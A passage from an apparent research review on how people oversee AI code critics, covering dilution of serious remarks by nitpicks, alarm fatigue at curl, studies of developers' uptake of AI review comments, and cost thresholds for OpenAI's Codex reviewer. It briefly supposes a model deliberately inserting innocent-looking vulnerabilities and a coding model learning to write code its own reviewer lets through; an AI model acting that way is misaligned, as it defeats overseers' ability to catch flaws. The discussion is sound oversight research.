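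For example, one function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. Of the programmers who saw a correct claim about the function, 92% accepted it. Only 10% of those who saw an incorrect claim noticed that it failed when an element appeared twice in the first list.

A remark in a critique is also a claim about code. If programmers judged remarks as accurately as those other claims, they would dismiss about a quarter of the correct ones and accept about half of the false alarms, even if they saw the remarks one at a time. The real figures may well differ, because people may be warier of a criticism than of a statement that the code works. But any test of noise needs to measure how many correct remarks people would reject without it.

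Ten other programmers reasoned aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that a claim was wrong, they used a counterexample, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. This suggests that a critic should supply a failing input with its remark, as the critic in the tree problem did, so that the reader doesn't have to invent one.

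### Dilution

Minor remarks may also lead readers to give important information less weight, even when they notice it. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that irrelevant details about a person weakened the effect of relevant ones on people's predictions. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* gives the example of a student, Tom, whose study habits count for less once the description also mentions his grandparents and his casual games of pool.

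An earlier experiment by Shanteau makes the error easy to calculate. People judged which of two boxes an experimenter was drawing beads from. One held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After two white beads, people gave the mostly white box a 69.3% chance on average. The correct answer is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The next two beads were white and red. Their estimate should have stayed the same, because such a pair is equally likely from either box (0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7). It fell to 64.0%, and after another white and red pair it fell to 60.6%.

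One explanation is that people average the evidence when they should add it up. Suppose an overseer grades remarks by severity from 0 to 10, giving 9 to the remark about /safedir_private and 1 to each of three nitpicks. The average is 9 for the serious remark alone and 3 with the nitpicks included, even though the extra flaws don't make the code any safer. An overseer who decides by the worst remark would reject the function either way, but one who goes by a general impression might accept it when the nitpicks are included.

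The best evidence for this kind of dilution comes from drug advertising. US rules require television commercials for prescription drugs to list serious side effects and common minor ones. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested whether including the minor ones makes a drug seem safer. In the first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects.

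People who heard a drug's full list of side effects rated them as less severe overall than people who heard only the serious ones. They remembered slightly more of the serious side effects (3.18 versus 2.78), so they had not missed them. Remembering more of the serious side effects made people rate the drug as more dangerous only if they had heard no minor ones.

The effect also appeared in printed advertisements for other drugs. Across the experiments it averaged 0.285 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw only the serious side effects would give a higher severity rating than a random person who saw the full list about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is modest, and the minor side effects had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. An overseer's rating of a program might likewise shift a little without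 changing the decision.

Sivanathan and Kakkar also found no significant difference between listing the minor side effects before the serious ones and listing them after. Printing the serious ones in larger, bold red text, however, eliminated the dilution. If critiques work the same way, putting the serious remark first would help a reader who is short of time, but visibly labeling its severity would do more for a reader inclined to discount it.

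The dilution effect is more reliable in some settings than in others. According to *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, many studies have replicated it, including some on legal and social reasoning. But *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) did not reproduce it in a preregistered experiment where 796 people predicted grade point averages, a task close to the example of Tom.

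Psychologists also disagree about why dilution happens, and their explanations have different implications for critiques. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant details matter because they make a person seem more or less typical of a category. By that account, a nitpick could make a serious flaw more believable if it is typical of badly broken code, and less believable if it is typical of polished code. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to people's assumption, from everyday conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. Readers might then discount nitpicks more easily if they knew that the critic reports everything it notices. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, by Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, challenges the usual view that people combine the evidence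 badly.

Nitpicks are closer to minor side effects, because they are relevant but weak, while generic remarks are closer to the details about Tom's grandparents. The drug experiments are therefore the better guide to nitpicks, but their participants rated a whole list, whereas an overseer needs to act on a single item in it.

### An experiment that would test the premise

No published experiment on AI critiques seems to have kept the serious remark the same and varied only the padding around it. Tufano and colleagues could have done so by adding a fourth group, whose review listed every inserted issue alongside GPT-4's minor remarks, and comparing it with the group given the complete review. The evidence that minor remarks make people overlook a serious flaw reported in the same critique is mostly indirect. There is better evidence that people fail to check or stop looking.

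A direct test could work as follows:

1. Collect proposed code changes, half of them sound and half with one serious flaw that a hidden test confirms.
2. Write one remark that reports each serious flaw, and never change its wording.
3. Add no other remarks, three or nine. Use nitpicks in some critiques and false alarms in others. For sound changes, show the added remarks alone.
4. Put the serious remark first for some readers and last for others, and vary how much time they have.
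5. Ask each reader to accept or reject the change and give the reason.

The software should also record which remarks appeared on the reader's screen and whether the reader ran the code. If padding does harm only when time is short and the serious remark comes last, readers are probably not reaching it. If padding does harm even when the remark comes first and time is ample, readers are probably discounting it. If most readers never run the code, even when the serious remark stands alone, shorter critiques will not solve the problem.

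The sound changes are essential because a long list of complaints may make readers reject everything, which would look like excellent flaw detection if every change were flawed. Asking readers why they rejected a change guards against a similar mistake, since they might reject a flawed change because of a false alarm. To find out whether readers stop looking for other flaws when they have a critique, some changes would need a second serious flaw that the critique doesn't mention, and another group would need to review those changes without a critique.

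The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose 80% of readers reject a flawed change when the serious remark stands alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70% when it appears among minor ones, a study would need about 290 decisions in each of the two groups. Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews per condition.

Researchers could run a first trial cheaply with AI judges. They could add nitpicks to the critiques from the three pairings in which judges checked the critic's claims, then see whether the judges still rejected the wrong answers. This wouldn't show how people respond, but it would test whether padding can make a reader that normally checks claims miss a serious flaw. If neither people nor models missed more flaws with nine extra remarks than with none, the third premise would have to depend on overseers losing trust, over many critiques,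 in a critic that keeps wasting their time.

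## How people respond to a continuing stream of AI criticism

Someone who reads critiques every day may stop reading carefully if most of the remarks have been a waste of time. Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear alarms all day respond to them more slowly or not at all. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms from bedside monitors in one hospital's intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 88.8% were false.

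Ignoring alarms can be reasonable when few of them are real. Suppose a programmer needs four hours to check a report of a security hole, and a hole that goes unnoticed takes 40 hours to clean up later. If 15% of reports are real, each four-hour check saves six hours of cleanup on average, so checking is worthwhile. If only 5% are real, each check saves just two hours, and the programmer would save time by ignoring every report. But one in 20 of those reports would be real, and the harm to the software's users might far outweigh the 40 hours of cleanup.

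People can also wear out when nearly every alarm is real. A more accurate critic would raise fewer false alarms, but it wouldn't help a team that has more real problems than it can handle. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, faced both situations within about a year.

### curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl and is still a lead developer. In *The pressure* (2026), he estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Starting in 2019, the project offered bounties for reports of security vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed ones. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

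*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report of a crash in a function that did not exist, with an invented debugging session. Such reports took a long time to disprove. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week by September 2025, and each took hours to several days to assess. At those rates, the team could expect at least five weeks between real vulnerabilities.

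The team kept reading the reports anyway. It tried to reduce the number of bad ones by banning people who submitted them and, on January 31, 2026, ending the bounty. Stenberg complained of wasted time and a serious mental toll. He didn't complain that the team had overlooked real vulnerabilities, though an overlooked one might never have come to light. He thought AI was only part of the problem, because human reporters had become worse too, and he suspected that the money attracted bad reports. However, other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in bad reports.

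Reports dropped off after the bounty ended, then returned around March 2026. They were much better than before but arrived at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

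A report of a real vulnerability takes more work than a false one. The team can close a false report once it has shown that the bug isn't real. If the report is true, someone also has to judge how serious the problem is, write a fix, work out when the bug first appeared, and publish an advisory. The work per report therefore increased as reports became more accurate, while the number of reports also grew.

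In his weekly report of October 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that about ten new reports a day were still arriving. At four hours each, they would take 40 hours of work a day, most of what seven people could do even if they all worked on curl full time. Two days later, the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Only vulnerabilities that seem high or critical in severity still go through the private channel, and more than 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below that level.

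In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice to disregard AI reports, because they identify real problems. By then, invented reports had practically disappeared. His remaining complaints are that the reports run to hundreds of lines, are often repetitive, and are wrong about whether a bug is a security vulnerability. But they often include a good demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI explanations.

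In November, curl received 45 reports at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Precision was 91% counting every real bug, but only 11% counting just vulnerabilities, which is what the reports claimed to have found. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. That 11% is lower than the share of reports curl confirmed before 2025, but Stenberg considers these reports high in quality because most of them led to a bug worth fixing.

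The service had rated one finding as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The team lowered the medium one to low, but it was among the five real vulnerabilities, so a reader who started with the top-rated report would have started with a real one. Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

A filter that removed false reports would have solved most of curl's problem in 2025, but by November 2026 it would have removed only four of these 45 reports. curl's experience supports the idea that a stream of criticism can exhaust its readers, but not the idea that exhausted readers miss serious flaws. curl's maintainers are also unusually conscientious, and some sell support for the software, so they have strong reasons to read everything.

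### What developers do with AI comments

Developers who receive AI comments on a proposed change can more easily ignore them. Three studies of GitHub projects measured how often developers act on such comments, but each defined "acting on" a comment differently.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, checked, for each comment, whether later edits in the accepted code addressed at least one of its points. They used AI models to judge this, after testing the models against human labels. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted comments whose discussion someone had marked as resolved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counted only comments that proposed replacement code, and checked whether the accepted change ended up closer to the proposal than to the original.

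| Study | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later edit addresses it | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks it as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool | Not measured |
| *Human-AI Synergy* | The proposed code is largely adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

(OpenAI reports that about half of its own reviewer's comments lead to a change.)

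The rates in the second row are probably high largely because the study counts resolved comments as accepted, and a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Developers in that study resolved or otherwise accepted 75.5% of the AI comments that included ready-made code. In *Human-AI Synergy*, developers adopted only 16.6% of the code that AI reviewers proposed. The projects and tools differed, but the gap is so large that many resolved comments probably didn't lead to the proposed edit.

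The 16.6% figure leaves out comments that helped in another way. Among 383 rejected AI proposals that someone had replied to, the same study found that the developer fixed the problem differently in 24.0%, the proposal was wrong in 28.7%, and it was unnecessary in 16.4%. A low rate can therefore mean that developers ignore good comments, rightly reject bad ones, or solve the problem in their own way.

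Vagueness explains only part of why developers act on AI comments less often than human ones. Sun and colleagues classed 24.8% of the comments by the most widely used tool as too general to act on, compared with 3.7% of human comments. But among comments with a specific suggestion, developers acted on 9.2% of the AI ones and about 79% of the human ones (the latter calculated from the published figures). Many of the AI comments came from GPT-3.5, which is now very old. With the most widely used tool, developers acted on 5.5% of the specific comments from GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% of those from GPT-4 models.

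Another result from this study looks like alarm fatigue. With the same tool, developers acted on 12.8% of specific comments when they had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. Sun and colleagues suggest that getting a lot of unrequested feedback makes developers less willing to respond. But developers may also request reviews when they expect to need them, and across all four tools the difference was not statistically significant.

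In the same study, developers with at most 124 earlier commits to a project (a commit is a saved set of changes) acted on 16.1% of specific AI comments, while those with more than 1,013 acted on 3.3%. For human comments, the drop was proportionally much smaller, from about 80% to 61%. The experienced developers may have learned to ignore the tools, and they may also have made fewer of the mistakes the tools could find. The study didn't follow individual developers over time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

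### Length and ready-made fixes

Cynthia and colleagues tested whether developers act less often on longer comments, using about 53,000 comments by three AI reviewers. Accepted comments had a median length of 356 characters, compared with 405 for the rest. After accounting for other features, longer comments were still slightly less likely to be accepted. If the statistical model used natural logarithms, as is usual, doubling a comment's length would lower its chance of acceptance from about 71% to 70%. For comments about bugs and other functional problems, the chance would fall from about 67% to 64%.

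Conciseness, as rated by an AI judge, also made little difference to whether developers accepted a comment. Ready-made code mattered more. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included it and 64.6% of those that didn't. The difference was similar for functional problems (74.4% versus 61.3%), so it doesn't come only from typos and other easy fixes. None of these features predicted acceptance well, though. The full model had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

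This is evidence against wordiness being the main reason developers ignore AI comments. But the study compared individual comments, so it can't show whether developers gradually stop reading a reviewer that always writes at length. Stenberg's complaint about long reports could also be true, because a reader can resent a report's length and still act on it.

Developers rarely explain why they ignore a comment. Of the 15,652 comments that nobody marked as resolved, only 1,056 received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of these discussions by theme. The developer defended a deliberate design decision in 112, the AI was wrong in 67, and the developer dismissed the comment as having little value in only 11. Useless comments may still have been common, since a developer who finds a comment useless has little reason to answer it.

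### Does noise lead developers to abandon changes?

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) links noisy AI reviews to developers abandoning the whole change. Among changes written by AI coding agents, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

To explain the difference, the team looked at the 98 changes in the first group that developers had closed without merging. They searched the comments for keywords related to serious problems, such as crashes and security vulnerabilities, or to important ones, such as poor performance. They calculated what share of each change's comments counted as "signal". The share was 30% or less in 59 of the 98, and the team concluded that noise contributes substantially to abandonment.

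The conclusion doesn't follow, because they didn't score the 127 merged changes. If about 76 of those (60%) also had a signal share of 30% or less, noise would be equally common in merged and abandoned changes. The comparison between automated and human reviewers doesn't support the conclusion either. People may not bother to review a change that nobody wants, so a lack of human comments could be a sign that the change was already likely to fail.

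Keywords are also a poor measure of signal. The remark that `startswith("/safedir")` also accepts `/safedir_private/keys.txt` describes a serious flaw but contains no obvious alarm word, so a keyword search could easily count it as noise. The researchers manually checked the comments that matched a keyword, but that would not recover the ones the search had missed. Many changes had only a few comments, so misclassifying one could move a change from mostly signal to mostly noise.

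Some of the automated reviewers were conventional security scanners, not AI critics. GitHub's scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 abandoned changes, more than any other reviewer. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether noise from AI critics makes developers abandon changes.

### Is human review effort falling?

If people are tiring of AI criticism, they might also put less effort into their own reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measured human review in open-source projects at 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. But their comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use.

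Comments per line fell while the amount of code grew. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, the number of comments on that person's code would have risen by about 30% (2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30). For contributors who used AI, the same calculation gives a rise of about 9%. These figures are rough because they combine a median for regular contributors with an average over a wider group of changes, but they suggest that reviewers may be writing as many comments as before and spreading them over nearly three times as much code.

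Fewer comments per line is still a problem for oversight if the new code has as many flaws per line as the old code. In some places, people may barely be reading the code. The same paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he hardly looks at raw code anymore. But none of this shows that AI comments caused the decline. A reviewer might write less because there is too much code to read, because the code looks polished, or because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problem. If the AI has already pointed it out, writing less could save effort without any loss of quality.

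The best evidence of change in individual reviewers comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes. As they gained experience with such changes, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, although only 65% of reviewers showed the pattern.

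Reviewers could be getting careless or correctly learning which AI-written changes they can trust. To find out, researchers would need to know how many flaws the reviewers approved at the start and at the end. Because the reviewers were checking code written by AI, their behavior is only indirect evidence about how people respond to AI critiques.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real if more changes are getting reviewed but each review is less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse depending on how researchers count. For example, AI-written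 changes get independent human review either more or less often than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who prompted the AI counts as an independent reviewer.

The team then analyzed blog posts and online discussions to learn why review might be changing. Programmers said a heavy load leads to shallow reviews because some reviewers skim when they don't have time to read everything, and others lose the motivation to review well. One wrote that a few hours of reading AI-generated code was more draining than spending twice as long writing code. Agarwal and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses to test, and note that AI may have written some of the posts.

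An experiment could separate the effect of AI comments from that of AI-written code. A company could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without an AI critic's comments for six months, giving both groups similar mixes of human-written and AI-written changes. Researchers would then compare how many known flaws each group caught in the first month and the last. To separate the effect of noise from that of volume, they would also need to vary the critic's precision while keeping the number of comments the same.

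## When a remark is worth making

Readers would tire less quickly if critics made only the remarks that repay the time it takes to check them. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published a rule for this, based on their work on the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer should make the remarks that score highest on this sum:

P(correct) × cost saved − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

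A remark about a real flaw can avoid the harm that flaw would cause. The reader has to check the remark whether or not it is right. A wrong remark can also do further damage, such as prompting a needless change to working code.

A remark is worth making if the sum is above zero. Let p be the chance that the remark is right, S the cost saved, V the checking cost and F the false-alarm cost. The condition is then pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(S + F) > V + F, or

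p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a remark takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A bug that would waste 120 minutes is worth reporting if the chance that it's real is above 15/125, or 12%. For a flaw that would waste 6,000 minutes (100 hours), the threshold is 15/6,005, or about 0.25%. For a style point that would save 5 minutes, the threshold is 150%, so it's never worth raising. Even if it's certainly right, the reader spends 10 minutes checking it to save 5.

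A single confidence cut-off for all remarks is therefore a mistake. With a cut-off of 50%, a critic would make the style point and lose 5 minutes. The critic would also withhold a remark with a 40% chance of exposing the 6,000-minute flaw, which is worth 2,387 minutes on average.

The threshold also depends on how long a remark takes to check. Trębacz needed an hour for some of hers. At the other extreme, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, report that explanations written by a model cut the time to check a bug warning at the Chinese company Tencent from about 10 minutes to about 3. With the false-alarm cost still at 5 minutes, the thresholds are:

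| Cost saved if right | 3-minute check | 10-minute check | 60-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | Never worth making | Never worth making |
| 120 minutes | 6.4% | 12% | 52% |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.13% | 0.25% | 1.1% |

A critic that supplies a failing input can therefore afford to report bugs it is less sure of.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule scores each remark separately, as if the overseer had time for all of them. Suppose an overseer can check only three remarks, and a critique has three that are worth 100 minutes each. A fourth remark worth 20 minutes passes the test, but if the overseer checks it in place of one of the others, the critique loses 80 minutes of value. (CriticGPT's length setting dealt with this only crudely, by adding the same bonus for every remark.)

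The calculation also omits lost trust, unless F, the time lost to a false alarm, already includes it. Suppose one false alarm makes an overseer one percentage point less likely to check each of the critic's next 100 remarks, and those remarks are worth 50 minutes each on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 × 50 = 50 minutes, which raises F from 5 to 55. The threshold for the 120-minute bug triples, from 12% to 37%, while the threshold for the 6,000-minute flaw rises to only 1.1%. No published study seems to have measured how much a false alarm reduces trust, so the right threshold for ordinary bugs is quite uncertain.

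The rule also assumes that the overseer acts on every correct remark. If overseers recognized only 74% of them, as programmers did with correct claims about short functions, a correct remark about the 120-minute bug would save about 89 minutes on average, and the bug's threshold would be 16%. The estimated savings should also include only harm that nothing else would have prevented. A bug that the project's automated tests will catch anyway is hardly worth a remark, which is one reason Trębacz wants a reviewer to complement existing tools instead of duplicating them.

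The hardest part may be estimating p. To apply a threshold of 0.25%, a critic has to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the research on calibration gives little reason to think that current models can. The rule is more useful as a guide for writing a critic's instructions than as a calculation for each remark.

### The Codex reviewer

OpenAI released the reviewer in September 2025 as part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), this one searches the whole project, compares the change with its stated purpose, and runs code and tests to see whether a suspected bug is real. It can then rule out some false alarms itself, using computer time instead of the reader's time.

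To evaluate it, experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. GPT-5 with a default prompt and only the changed code found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole repository and letting it run code improved recall and precision, and training it specifically for code review improved them further. Trębacz says even these engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain, which makes the ratings less reliable than they seem.

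Instructions can shift an AI reviewer toward precision or recall. Trębacz and colleagues tried a range of instructions. The strictest asked only for severe bugs that the model was sure of, and the loosest asked for as many remarks as it could make. Codex's default on GitHub is near the strict end. According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Codex code review in GitHub*, it posts only issues graded P0 or P1, the highest priorities. A project can change which issues get those grades by adding guidance to a file called AGENTS.md, such as an instruction to treat typos in documentation as P1.

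To apply the rule, the critic can use such a file to learn how much a flaw would harm this particular project. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from Codex's own code. A change that renames the notification "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done" compiles and looks like harmless tidying. But Codex Cloud listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer that doesn't know this has no reason to mention the new name, or might treat it as a matter of style.

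On a set of test changes, reviewers with such rules reported 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. Some improvement was to be expected, because the required findings were exactly the problems the rules describe. The tests also included safe changes that should not have drawn a remark, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them. He warns that broad instructions easily create noise and that too many rules compete for the model's attention. He advises deleting any rule whose removal wouldn't change the review.

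Trębacz and colleagues also report that, in use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex's cloud agent, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On human-written changes, 53% of comments do.

If every comment that led to a change was right and every other comment was wrong, p would be 0.46 for the Codex-written changes. If checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5, the average comment would save at least as much time as it takes if missing a real flaw would waste at least 28 minutes. Many bugs waste more time than that. However, a few very valuable comments can raise the average even when many others are worthless. A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, particularly because authors often had Codex make the change.

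The gap between 46% and 53% matters because the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. It might miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, or learn to write code that its reviewer lets through. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. But both rates describe only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure how many mistakes it missed.

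Another of their experiments is less reassuring. They tested the reviewer on known issues with varying amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious issues on a small budget, but it consistently found more of them in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The test could include only issues that people had already confirmed, so it doesn't measure whether the reviewer can find flaws that both people and earlier reviewers had missed.

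All these figures come from a company describing its own product. OpenAI also reports that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive and that fewer accepted changes need bug fixes later. The percentage covers only people who chose to react, and OpenAI gives no numbers or comparison group for the claim about bug fixes. The figures make it plausible that developers find the reviewer useful, but they don't show how many serious flaws it misses.

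### A more sensitive critic for training

OpenAI doesn't want to use the same critic for training. As a model learns to write code, automated checks decide which attempts earn a reward, and Trębacz and colleagues would rather those checks raise false alarms than miss mistakes.

No person reads the training critic's remarks, so checking them takes almost no time, and a false alarm wastes only one of a great many practice attempts. If V is 0 and F is 1 minute, the rule's threshold for the 120-minute bug falls from 12% to 0.8%. The training critic can also have extra information about what the task requires, whereas a reviewer of real changes has to infer what the developer meant.

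False alarms in training do little harm only if they are fairly random. If the critic flags the same harmless pattern every time, the model will learn to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues worry that too much training against such a critic would make a model overcautious or give it an artificial style, which would frustrate users.

### The case against putting precision first

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first for the critic that people read, reasoning that developers bypass safety measures that are slow or noisy. If half the teams turn off a reviewer that finds 90% of serious flaws, it will catch only 45% overall, fewer than a reviewer that finds 60% and stays on everywhere.

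Oversight exists largely for flaws that are rare, severe and hard to be sure about. Tests or complaints tend to reveal obvious bugs anyway. A vulnerability that a model inserted on purpose would probably look innocent, and a critic might have only a faint suspicion to report. A policy of reporting only severe and certain flaws would suppress that suspicion.

The rule doesn't support such a policy. A remark with a 0.5% chance of exposing a 6,000-minute flaw is above the threshold and worth about 15 minutes on average. But almost nobody would keep reading a critic that was wrong 199 times out of 200. The argument for precision therefore rests almost entirely on attention and trust, which the rule leaves out.

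Saying nothing can also mislead people, because they read silence as approval. Trębacz already sees colleagues treating a clean review as a sign that code is safe. If 5% of changes have a serious flaw and the reviewer catches 60% of them, about 2.1% of the changes that pass without comment are still flawed. With a reviewer that catches 90%, the figure is 0.5%.

User feedback won't correct this, because developers can't react to a remark the critic never made. Trębacz acknowledges the risk of favoring what a company can measure over the worst cases.

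Tencent takes the opposite approach with its static analyzer, a conventional program that looks for bugs without running the code. According to Du and colleagues, who interviewed five of the company's developers and reviewers, people inspect every warning. If the first person calls a warning false, a second person checks it. The study's dataset has 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. At 10 minutes per inspection, with each false alarm inspected twice, that comes to 7,610 minutes, or 72 minutes per real bug. Du and colleagues excluded many false alarms whose surrounding code was incomplete. With those included, more than 90% of the warnings were false, which raises the inspection time to at least 190 minutes per real bug.

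Tencent can do this because inspecting warnings is part of its routine. Developers who can switch a tool off won't spend three hours per bug on it. So precision should come first where reading is optional and the likely flaws are minor. When flaws are severe, recall should come first, which requires the organization to make checking part of somebody's job.

### Ranking and short lists

A critic can avoid some of this conflict by ranking its remarks by expected cost, which is the chance that a remark is right times the cost it would save. Here are four invented remarks, again with 10-minute checks and 5-minute false alarms:

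| Remark | Chance it is right | Cost saved if right (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) | Value after checking and false alarms (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible security hole | 5% | 6,000 | 300 | 285 |
| Likely bug | 60% | 120 | 72 | 60 |
| Far-fetched security hole | 0.2% | 6,000 | 12 | −3 |
| Style point | 100% | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Ranking remarks by confidence would put a minor style point first if the critic was sure of it, while ranking them by severity alone would put a far-fetched flaw ahead of a likely bug. If some remarks take much longer to check than others, the overseer should compare their value per minute of checking.

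Ranking lets overseers stop when they run out of time, but it doesn't shorten the critique. A critic could instead show a short list and keep the rest available on request. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its AI reviewer, describes similar features. The reviewer marks each finding as important, a nit, or a bug that predates the change. It posts findings beside the relevant lines and in a table sorted by severity. A project can limit it to five nits per review, with a count of the others in the summary, or tell it to report problems in certain folders only "if near-certain and severe". When developers run a review themselves, a low effort setting returns fewer, more certain findings, while higher settings cover more but may include doubtful ones.

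Hiding nits this way loses little. The danger is that a critic will mistake a serious flaw for a nit and put it in the longer list, which few people will open after a reassuring summary. In the long reviews that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Yang and colleagues, showing only three remarks would have hidden about a quarter of the bugs it had found. A short list is therefore safer when someone has tested the critic's severity grades.

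The documentation also suggests requiring any claim about how the code behaves to cite a specific line. This is another way to reduce noise, because it makes remarks quicker to check and harder to invent.

### Filtering remarks with a second model

Another approach is to have a second model read each remark and block the poor ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, trained such a filter on developers' reactions to an AI reviewer at a large internet company. They counted a remark as poor if it was wrong or if the drawbacks of acting on it would far outweigh the benefits, a definition similar to OpenAI's rule.

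The reactions were unreliable training data. Developers could accept a remark, reject it or ignore it, and busy developers ignored many good ones. Yu and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They trained six versions of a model to separate good remarks from poor ones. All six learned from rejected remarks as examples of poor ones. The good examples were accepted remarks mixed with ignored ones, whose share ranged from none to half. The more ignored remarks a version had seen as good, the more reluctant it was to block anything.
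2. They tested combinations of these versions on remarks that senior engineers had labeled. They chose the combination that blocked the most poor remarks for each good one it lost, provided that it blocked at least 40% of the poor ones.
3. That combination relabeled the whole set of nearly 75,000 remarks.
4. A final model learned from the new labels and became the filter.

In the strict version, the chosen models had to agree unanimously before labeling a remark as poor. In the other version, a majority was enough. Yu and colleagues then tested the filters on 500 good and 500 poor remarks about open-source projects:

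| Filter | Poor remarks blocked | Good remarks lost | Pays off if a good remark saves less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptRM, strict | 42.4% | 9.6% | 275 minutes |
| ConceptRM, majority vote | 56.8% | 18.0% | 199 minutes |
| Same model trained on the raw reactions | 78.0% | 39.2% | 129 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a prompt | 71.0% | 46.4% | 102 minutes |

The last column assumes that 20 of a critic's 100 remarks are good, that each check takes 10 minutes and that each false alarm wastes another 5. It is not from the study. Under these assumptions, the strict filter would block about 34 poor remarks, saving 15 minutes each, or 509 minutes in total. It would also block about 1.9 good remarks, so it would break even if each of those would have saved 275 minutes.

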